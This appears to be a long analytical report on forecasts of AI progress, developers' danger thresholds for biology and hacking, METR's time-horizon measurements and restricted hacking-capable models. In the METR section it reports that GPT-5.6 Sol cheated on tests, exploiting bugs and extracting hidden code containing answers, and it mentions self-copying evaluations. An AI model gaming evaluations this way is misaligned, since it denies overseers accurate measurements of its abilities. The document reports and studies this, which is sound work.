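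By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI test results, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
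| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If an event given a 25% chance happens, that is only weak evidence of a bad forecast, since a quarter of such events should happen. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not four separate mistakes, because anyone who expected language models to improve slowly would have been wrong about all of them.

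General caution about new technology can't explain why the participants underestimated AI, because they overestimated progress in two other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 (experts) or $4.50 (superforecasters) per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually captured.

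Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or things that change slowly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was still no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

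Experts on a newer panel also underestimated AI progress in coding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test soon after the survey closed.

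### What the tournament asked about AI and pathogens

The tournament's organisers also asked participants to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the superforecasters' median was 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI. Their median for engineered pathogens was 0.8%, compared with 3% among biological-risk experts.

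The tournament treated AI and engineered pathogens as separate causes of catastrophe and did not list hacking or persuasion, so these figures do not rank AI hazards. Forecasters did not have to predict whether AI would help people make weapons before it helped them break into computers. It is also unclear which category would cover a pathogen made with AI. Williams suggests that some experts may have been thinking of an AI that deliberately released a pathogen, a scenario that the more detailed questions about biological risk might have missed.

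Little is recorded about why participants answered as they did about engineered pathogens. The organisers worried that debating how a pathogen could cause a catastrophe might produce dangerous ideas, so they put those questions in a separate survey and did not ask for reasons. Only seven biological-risk experts completed the final version.

The main tournament included less sensitive questions, such as how many biological weapon attacks would each kill more than 1,000 people by 2050. The experts' medians added up to 3.4 such attacks and the superforecasters' to 2, both above the historical rate. Most teams thought technology would make dangerous pathogens easier to create, but many participants doubted that anyone would want to use one when other weapons were easier to aim. Amodei later called a similar objection about motive the best one to his own view.

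The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the questions with known answers and their estimates of long-term risk. Trusting the most accurate participants therefore does little to settle such disagreements.

### The AI 2025 survey

The survey came closer to comparing AI hazards, because the same people answered questions about four of them. AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo works. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025.

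The respondents were not typical of the public or of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the organisers recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. About three quarters of respondents said they had professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. This group was probably more likely than others to overestimate dangerous capabilities.

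OpenAI's Preparedness Framework then had four risk levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. For each category, the organisers asked whether OpenAI would report a higher level before safeguards by the end of 2025 than it had for its o1-preview model.

| Risk category | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
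| CBRN weapons | Medium to High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Autonomy | Low to Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 |
| Persuasion | Medium to High | 40% | Void | None |

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The persuasion question became void when OpenAI dropped that category.

Published accounts of the survey disagree about the starting levels. Binksmith and colleagues write at one point that o1-preview was Low for CBRN and Medium for hacking, whereas Epoch AI gives Medium for CBRN and Low for hacking. Epoch AI appears to be right. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, which covers a model released soon after the survey closed, still rates hacking Low, although it describes o3-mini as the first model to reach Medium for autonomy. Respondents were also asked whether CBRN would reach High and hacking would reach Medium, which fits Epoch AI's version because each is one level above the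 rating it gives.

Two of the predicted changes had happened within about five weeks of the survey closing. OpenAI gave o3-mini a higher autonomy rating, which it attributed to the model's improved coding and research engineering. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, then rated Deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, Medium for hacking. Respondents had given these changes a 65% and a 60% chance, respectively, of happening by the end of the year.

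### How good the forecasts were

A Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. For hacking, the median forecast was 0.6 and the answer was yes, so the score is (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The scores for hacking, CBRN and autonomy average 0.26, so these forecasts were no better than forecasting 50% each time. The 30% forecast for CBRN accounts for most of the error.

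The average score of 0.26 is better than it sounds. If the true chances had been 60%, 30% and 65%, someone who knew them exactly would still expect an average score of about 0.23, because forecasts near 50% can't score very well on average. The difference between 0.23 and 0.26 is too small to mean much with only three questions, especially since all three depended on the same company and on related models.

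The average also depends on whether the CBRN question is counted. When OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, it began tracking biological and chemical risks without radiological and nuclear ones. Binksmith and colleagues wrote in May that the question would be void, but it counted as a yes in the final results. Without it, the average would cover only hacking and autonomy and would be 0.14, which is much better than always saying 50%.

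The three scores are weak evidence of how well this group forecast. The individual probabilities are more useful because they show that respondents thought a High rating for CBRN was fairly unlikely within the year.

### Why the table does not rank the hazards

Respondents gave hacking a 60% chance of a higher rating and CBRN a 30% chance. CBRN was already rated Medium, one level above hacking, so if hacking rose one level and CBRN didn't change, both would be rated Medium. The forecasts therefore don't mean that respondents expected hacking to become dangerous first.

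OpenAI's rules allowed it to release a model rated Medium, but a model rated High needed safeguards that brought its risk down to Medium before release. A forecaster could therefore expect OpenAI to announce a Medium rating readily but to deliberate at length before announcing a High one.

A fair comparison requires forecasts of how likely each hazard was to reach High, but the organisers did not ask for one on hacking. A model would have to pass Medium to reach High, so a consistent forecaster would have given High a probability no greater than the one they gave Medium. The median for hacking reaching High would then have been between 0% and 60%, a range too wide to show whether forecasters expected CBRN or hacking to get there first.

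CBRN and persuasion started from the same level, so comparing them is the closest the survey comes to a ranking. Respondents gave persuasion a 40% chance of reaching "High" and CBRN a 30% chance. But OpenAI defined "High" separately for each category, so the difference could reflect the wording of those definitions rather than how soon respondents expected each danger.

### Why respondents doubted biological help

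A model qualified as High for CBRN if it could either enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat or give someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, enough extra help to create a CBRN threat.

Epoch AI read some respondents' reasons and found that many had argued that models would struggle to come up with a truly new threat. Epoch AI thinks they were right. But the definition also included giving non-experts meaningful help. Respondents did not expect models to do that either, much as the forecasters in the virology survey had underestimated how soon models would match a leading team.

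Some forecasters also thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk. That could have lowered the CBRN forecast a little, but the same reasoning applied to hacking and autonomy, so it doesn't explain why the CBRN forecast did so much worse.

Epoch AI concludes that respondents were wrong about help for non-experts, because GPT-5.2 seems to meet the definition. They were certainly wrong about OpenAI's decision, but it is less clear whether they were wrong about the models' ability. OpenAI had added safeguards to GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent because it could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. A respondent could have correctly predicted that beginners with the models of mid-2025 would do badly in a laboratory, as they did in the Active Site trial, and still have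 lost points, because the answer also depended on how much uncertainty OpenAI would tolerate.

### Hacking and coding scores

The survey also included hacking and coding tests, which depended less on a company's judgement. Cybench has 40 problems from professional hacking contests, the hardest of which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. The median respondent expected the best model to solve 62% of them by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 82%. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who came third in the survey, notes that this figure comes from Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 32 of the 39 problems Anthropic used.

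Part of the error came from the survey. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Binksmith and colleagues say they did not know of this result at the time. The median forecast was 27 points above the figure respondents saw. Adding the same gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

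The remaining error seems to have two causes. Epoch AI found that some respondents stressed how hard the problems were instead of extending the trend in scores. Many also expected companies to withhold high hacking scores because publishing them would attract scrutiny, but companies were more willing to publish than these respondents assumed.

Respondents overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The median forecast was 88%, and the best model reached 80.9%. Respondents had argued that coding suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and that companies were trying hard to raise this score. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound and is unsure why the result was lower. The starting point was again confusing. OpenAI had announced 71.7% for its o3 model while the survey was open, but the organisers did not count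 that score because it allowed five attempts at each problem.

In late 2024, even people who expected rapid progress underestimated AI at both hacking and biology, although the 60% and 30% in the table might suggest that they foresaw hacking and missed only biology. They were almost exactly right about a test of very hard mathematics and too optimistic about SWE-bench, so they did not simply expect too little of AI in general.

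Respondents were also too confident about hacking. Some gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Only 70% of these ranges contained the result for Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 87% for SWE-bench.

Kokotajlo and two of his colleagues forecast Cybench results particularly well compared with other respondents, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But one colleague's forecasts were worst on SWE-bench, and Kokotajlo's and the other colleague's were worst on a test of AI research skills. In each case they had expected faster progress than occurred. They may therefore have done well on Cybench more because they had high expectations of AI in general than because they had any special insight into hacking.

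## The order in which models crossed developers' own danger thresholds

Respondents to the AI 2025 survey predicted how OpenAI would rate its own models. Those ratings, and a similar decision by Anthropic, show when each company thought a dangerous ability had arrived or might have. Help with biological weapons reached OpenAI's High level in July 2025, seven months before hacking did. Hacking was the first ability to reach the Critical level, in September 2026.

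In late 2023 both companies decided which hazards to watch and how far each hazard would have to develop before they acted. Those decisions were partly predictions, because a company has little reason to build tests for a danger it doesn't expect.

### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023, eight weeks after Amodei's testimony. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic (2023) placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning that it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet useful enough to pose a real risk of catastrophe. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

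A model would need Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then have to protect the model better against theft and misuse. It promised to pause training if its safeguards didn't keep up with its models' capabilities.

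Anthropic's policy covered misuse for hacking as well as for CBRN weapons, but biological weapons were the "first area of effort". Anthropic planned to consult hacking experts "in the near future". It said it had focused its tests on the sources of catastrophe that it thought "most likely to arise first" and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable tests. This is close to a forecast that biology would come first, but the choice also depended on what Anthropic could test. Anthropic had just spent six months studying biology, so it may have started there partly because it knew how. The policy left misinformation to other parts of the company's work and so set no threshold for persuasion.

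Anthropic included hacking in its sample test for self-copying. The five example tasks included building a fake version of Anthropic's service that stole customers' access keys, writing a program that spread across undefended computers, and breaking into a flawed web service. Each would take an expert roughly two to eight hours. Anthropic was testing hacking as a skill that a runaway model would need, not measuring how much a model could help a criminal.

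Two of the policy's predictions can be checked. Anthropic thought the ASL-3 requirements might become relevant "in the next year or two", and it introduced them 20 months later. It also expected AI to increase the risk from attackers without state backing before it increased the risk from state-backed ones. Anthropic said the group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign was linked to the Chinese state, but the campaign fell far short of a catastrophe, so it doesn't refute the prediction.

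### OpenAI's framework of December 2023

Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, OpenAI would give a model separate ratings for hacking, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The company limited which models it could release and also promised to continue developing a model only if every rating was High or below with safeguards in place.

OpenAI did not say which category it expected to reach High first. It wrote that abilities might improve at different rates, so a rise in any one of them would trigger the rules. It also called its thresholds "speculative".

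The document ends with two imaginary scenarios. In one, a new model reaches High for persuasion. In the other, OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical for hacking within six months. OpenAI used the scenarios to illustrate its procedures and gave no sign that it thought these outcomes more likely than others, though the hacking scenario looks prescient now.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this document with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dropped the Low and Medium levels and redefined the other two. In the definitions below, a hardened target is a well-defended one, and a zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it.

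| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or gives someone with basic training enough help to create a threat | Gives someone with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat |
| Critical, biology | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or enables anyone at all to create a known threat, or makes a threat from start to finish using connected equipment | The same, without the part about anyone at all |
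| High, hacking | Develops valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Removes obstacles to hacking at scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets |
| Critical, hacking | Finds and exploits zero-days of every severity in all software projects without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal | The same, but with "many hardened real-world critical systems" in place of all software projects |

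The 2023 biology definitions also applied to chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons.

OpenAI made its Critical threshold easier to reach for hacking and slightly harder to reach for biology. The hacking change was reasonable, since no tester could check a model against all software, but it may have affected the rating of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical in 2026. The model probably would not have met the old definition by attacking hardened targets, because the outside testers at Irregular saw it make no successful attacks on fully hardened ones. It could still have qualified by devising a new kind of attack, a condition that OpenAI did not change.

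The change to the biology threshold probably did not affect the order. The condition OpenAI removed was about enabling anyone at all to create a known threat, and OpenAI is still not certain that Astra provides enough help even to people with basic training.

Even the original Critical level had seemed too high to some readers. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* but warned that "all could be lost" if OpenAI set that level wrong. He also wrote that the framework depended on OpenAI following its spirit and not gaming the measurements.

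### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

Since April 2025, OpenAI has tracked an ability only if the risk it creates meets five conditions. The ability must have a plausible path to harm, and testers must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be harm that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

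OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria but did not say which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

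The next day, Fortune reported the decision in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). The headline included the claim that OpenAI "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". OpenAI's stated position was narrower, since it continued to study persuasion and forbid some uses of it.

A critic could reply that OpenAI's definition of severe harm had settled the question in advance. The definition covers deaths, injuries and financial losses, so a model that swung a national election might not qualify. Yet sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had described persuasion at the Critical level as a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, which sounds severe by ordinary standards. But the conditions do distinguish persuasion from the hazards OpenAI kept, because damage from propaganda usually builds up slowly and people may have time to respond.

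OpenAI had already rated persuasion Medium, one level below High, so the removal also left no record of whether later models reached High. The models that beat champion debaters in 2026 would easily have met the old definition of Medium, which required them only to match typical human writing or conversation. It is unclear whether they would have reached High, which required the persuasive effect of a "country-wide change agent", because such a person has an audience as well as skill.

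Besides persuasion, OpenAI also stopped rating nuclear and radiological weapons and most of what it had called autonomy, and moved them to a list of subjects for research. That left biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research) as the only abilities for which a model could cross a threshold. Another ability could have advanced faster than any of these without OpenAI rating it.

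### The record from 2025 to 2026

The dates below come from the companies' own announcements and safety reports.

| Date | Company | Decision | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped rating persuasion | Persuasion did not meet the new conditions |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Introduced ASL-3 safeguards for CBRN weapons with Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule the threshold out |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Rated ChatGPT agent High for biology | Could not rule the threshold out |
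| February 2026 | OpenAI | Rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking | Chose to treat the model as High |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI | Warned that Astra might be Critical for hacking | Could not rule the threshold out |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI | Rated Astra Critical for hacking | Concluded that it met the definition |
| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI | Rated Astra High for biology and below High for self-improvement | Precaution for biology, test results for self-improvement |

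ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can use a computer to carry out tasks, and GPT-5.3-Codex is a model built for programming.

In June 2025, OpenAI executives said they expected forthcoming models to reach High in biology, according to Fortune (2025), and the first did so the following month. Fortune called High the company's highest risk tier, but Critical is higher. A reader misled by this error would think that biology had reached the top of the scale more than a year before hacking did.

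Anthropic reached a similar conclusion two months before OpenAI, which provides some support for putting biology first. But both companies relied on similar tests and the same general argument about people with basic training, so their conclusions were not independent.

Anthropic's policy may also have made hacking less likely to be the first threshold crossed. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, the version enacted in October 2024 tied ASL-3 to abilities such as developing CBRN weapons and doing AI research autonomously. The entry does not mention hacking. If hacking no longer had its own threshold, Anthropic's decision shows when the company became worried about biology but is little evidence of whether hacking was ahead or behind.

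### Ruling a threshold in and failing to rule it out

A company can say that a model has crossed a threshold, or only that it can no longer be sure the model hasn't. The first claim requires good evidence that the model can do what the threshold's definition describes, while the second requires only that the tests that used to reassure testers that it couldn't no longer do so.

A precautionary rating can be a good decision but a poor guide to when a model gained an ability. If a company thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, adding safeguards would be sensible, because a mistake could kill thousands of people. But if the company also rated the model High, there would be an 80% chance that the rating was premature.

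Astra's hacking rating went through both stages, starting as a precaution and becoming a finding 25 days later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after several days of tests, it could not rule out the Critical level. It continued testing but stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the definition of Critical.

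In biology, by contrast, OpenAI still describes the High rating as precautionary in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model fourteen months after the ChatGPT agent rating. The report's summary, however, states without qualification that Astra reaches High.

If precautionary ratings count, biology reached High seven months before hacking. If only confirmed ratings count, hacking came first at both levels, because a model that can break into many well-defended systems by itself has also removed the obstacles described in the High definition. OpenAI's first High rating for hacking may also have been precautionary. The company later wrote that it had "treated" the February model as High, which leaves open whether the model met the definition.

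But counting only confirmed ratings makes hacking more likely to rank first, because it is much easier to confirm. OpenAI's experts could test in a laboratory whether Astra could break into a real browser. They can't ask a novice to make a biological weapon, and safe substitutes such as the Active Site trial take months. A model could have met the definition of High for biology without anyone being able to confirm it.

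### How close the biology ratings were

OpenAI relies mainly on four written tests to decide whether a model might be High for biology. The tests cover the practical knowledge and problem-solving that it thinks novices lack in the laboratory. OpenAI compares the model's scores with levels based on human experts' performance.

| Test | Level that suggests High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
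|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge about making threats | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

OpenAI counts refusals as correct because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may know the answers, so the scores are an upper limit on what the model knows. Astra reached the expert level on the hands-on knowledge test only because refusals counted as correct. It refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests, and OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in its scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

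Astra passed three of the four tests by this method. OpenAI thinks two of them may have become too easy to be informative and is considering retiring both. It also wrote that laboratory trials "may ultimately change this conclusion". The scores justify caution, but they do not show that a beginner could make a weapon with Astra's help, especially since high-scoring models gave beginners little measurable benefit in a trial.

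Astra was further from Critical. OpenAI tested whether Astra could make predictions that would be useful in designing a new pathogen, and it missed the target score on all four tests. In one, Astra had to predict which altered versions of a virus's outer shell would still package genetic material. It scored 0.528, below the target of 0.600 and about the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529. In another, it had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter cells from different mammals. A version of Astra that did not refuse dangerous questions scored 0.45, compared with 0.43 for the previous model and a target of 0.75.

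OpenAI described these targets as preliminary and set three of them partly by surveying 14 outside experts. Still, Astra improved greatly at hacking while making little or no progress on these two tests. This suggests that the order at Critical reflects a difference in ability as well as the wording of the definitions.

Self-improvement did not reach even the High threshold. OpenAI defines High as having the same effect as giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Astra solved 78% of 41 real problems from OpenAI's research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix, but the company judged this score too low to suggest High.

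### Whether the levels are equally dangerous

OpenAI uses the same labels for every category. High means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of threat without a ready precedent. But the specific definitions measure different things in each category, so a High rating for biology and a High rating for hacking are not necessarily equally alarming.

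The High threshold for biology concerns what a person with basic training could do with the model's help, while the one for hacking largely concerns what the model could do alone. Even with the best advice, a novice might fail in the laboratory because of clumsy hands or contaminated samples. A hacking model doesn't need a novice to carry out the work, so its own skill matters more.

The Critical definitions differ even more. Skilled people already find zero-days in well-defended systems. A model can reach Critical for hacking by doing what the best human teams do, but across many systems and without help. It can reach Critical for biology in two ways. It could enable an expert to develop something comparable to a new member of the most dangerous class of biological agents, which few experts, if any, have done. Or it could control laboratory equipment and produce a threat without human involvement,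 which depends on progress in automation as well as in AI.

Hacking may have reached Critical first partly because OpenAI set a lower threshold for it. A fairer comparison might be based on when a model could match the best human specialists working alone in each field, or when it would raise expected deaths and financial losses by a given amount. OpenAI has published neither comparison, and the second would require estimates of how many people would attempt each kind of attack.

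The difference in potential harm also affects how soon a company should act. An epidemic can spread beyond anyone's control, whereas defenders can sometimes fix a software flaw within hours. A cautious company might therefore rate a model High in biology at a 10% chance of a dangerous ability, but wait for a 50% chance in hacking. Biology would then get the High rating first even if the two abilities were developing at the same speed.

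### Companies that write and grade their own tests

OpenAI and Anthropic choose the hazards, define the levels, run most of the tests and judge the results. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. The 2025 framework calls for a "holistic judgment", so passing a particular test does not automatically give a model a certain rating.

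Outsiders have some influence. Irregular and SecureBio both tested Astra before its release. But OpenAI's promises about outside checks have weakened. In 2023 it said that qualified independent parties would audit its ratings. In 2025 it said that if it thought a release warranted deeper testing, it would work with outside testers "when available and feasible".

A higher rating can require stronger safeguards and delay a model, which gives a company a reason to avoid one. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards. Some forecasters in the AI 2025 survey had expected such burdens to keep ratings down. The record since then doesn't show that they did. OpenAI raised its biology rating on uncertain evidence and announced the possible Critical rating before it had finished testing. A company might also welcome a high rating as proof that its model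 is powerful. Either motive could shift the date of a rating by months, and the High ratings for biology and hacking came only seven months apart.

The safeguards that a rating triggers are also open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the safeguard standard for a High rating "super vague" and says it leaves unclear how much assurance would be enough. A company that can meet the requirements in several ways may find it easier to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. It could then rate its models more honestly, but the public could learn less from those ratings about how well it has contained the danger.

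Both companies have continued to revise their scales. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company introduced ASL-3 safeguards. The main text of version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective on 8 July 2026, is organised around industry-wide recommendations, a safety roadmap and risk reports, and an appendix discusses the ASLs.

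In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after its warning about Astra, it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). (The title refers to a hacking test in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.) Two weeks later, OpenAI rated Astra using the 2025 definition of Critical.

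It is also unclear who will grade future models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026 (cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but OpenAI says the team still exists. If the company changes its definitions again, a future biology rating may not be comparable with the hacking rating it gave Astra.

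## Coding, agents and hacking from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI can change the definitions behind its danger ratings, but other organisations have measured the same abilities with their own tests. METR, which evaluates AI models, tracks the length of the programming tasks that AI agents can complete. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far they get in attacks on simulated company networks. In the spring of 2024, the best models could complete programming tasks that take a person a few minutes, and they struggled with beginner hacking problems. In November 2026, a model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts to break into a well-secured network that AISI had spent five months building.

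There is much less evidence that harm has grown at the same rate. In most documented cases, criminals and spies used ordinary commercial models to speed up methods they already knew.

### How METR measures coding agents

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure at METR because it was unclear what scores on AI tests meant in practice. Few people could tell from a score of 80% on a set of programming problems what job a model could do, but most have some idea of what a programmer can do in an hour.

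METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or computer security. METR then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task. Success rates usually fall as tasks get longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

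Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has a 50% chance of completing each two-hour task. METR originally put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

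### Growth from minutes to hours

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the time horizons of many models. The estimates in the table are based on the larger collection. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is the corrected one from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which summarises METR's data as of October 2026.

| Model | Date | Time horizon | Margin of error |
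|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Not given |
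| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours, if cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours |

The time horizon grew 64-fold in about 18 months between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, doubling roughly every three months. Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, so progress seems to have sped up.

The pace depends partly on which tasks METR uses. For models released since the start of 2024, METR estimated that the time horizon doubled every 89 days with the new task collection and every 109 days with the old one. Metavert gives a more recent estimate of 129 days for models since 2023, with a plausible range of 104 to 158. At that rate, the time horizon would grow about sevenfold in a year.

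In 2023, Steinhardt guessed that a model in 2030 could do several days of human work without help. In February 2026, four years before that date, Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take a person about one and a half eight-hour workdays. That figure applies only to the kind of task METR tests, and the model is as likely to fail as succeed at tasks of that length.

### Why the latest time horizons are unreliable

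The margin of error for GPT-5.6 Sol is far too wide to conclude from the last two rows of the table that progress stopped in the spring of 2026, even though the figures suggest this if taken literally. The model's estimate also depends on how METR treats cheating.

METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts these attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes. If METR excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

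METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still thought Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

Even a model that never cheated would be difficult to measure, because METR doesn't have enough hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the rest. Since May 2026 it has warned that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert reports that METR reviewed apparent successes on the longest tasks and rejected at least 16% of them as illegitimate.

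METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They have clear instructions and a computer can score the results, whereas a programmer at a company often has to work out what a colleague wants and fit new code into an old system. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, not someone who already knew the project. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a computer scored it.

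These problems affect the level of the time horizon more than its growth. A model that can do 12-hour test tasks might manage only two hours of ordinary office work, but the models of 2024 would have fallen short by a similar proportion. The evidence for very rapid growth up to early 2026 is therefore good, but the pace since then is uncertain. According to Metavert, METR still had no standard estimate for any of the newest leading models by October 2026.

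### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model like its predecessors but unusually good at hacking. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the model found thousands of serious zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and exploited some in every major operating system and web browser. It succeeded in 72.4% of attempts to write a working exploit and could combine several minor flaws into one powerful attack.

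Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to a select group of companies through a programme called Project Glasswing.

The case for restricting a model like this is that it could find the same flaws for a criminal as for the company responsible for a program. A criminal can use a flaw immediately, but a company has to write a repair, test it and get millions of people to install it, so the criminal has the advantage if both get the model on the same day. Giving it to defenders first provides some time to fix the most dangerous flaws, although organisations outside the chosen group have to wait for those repairs and can't use the model to search their own software.

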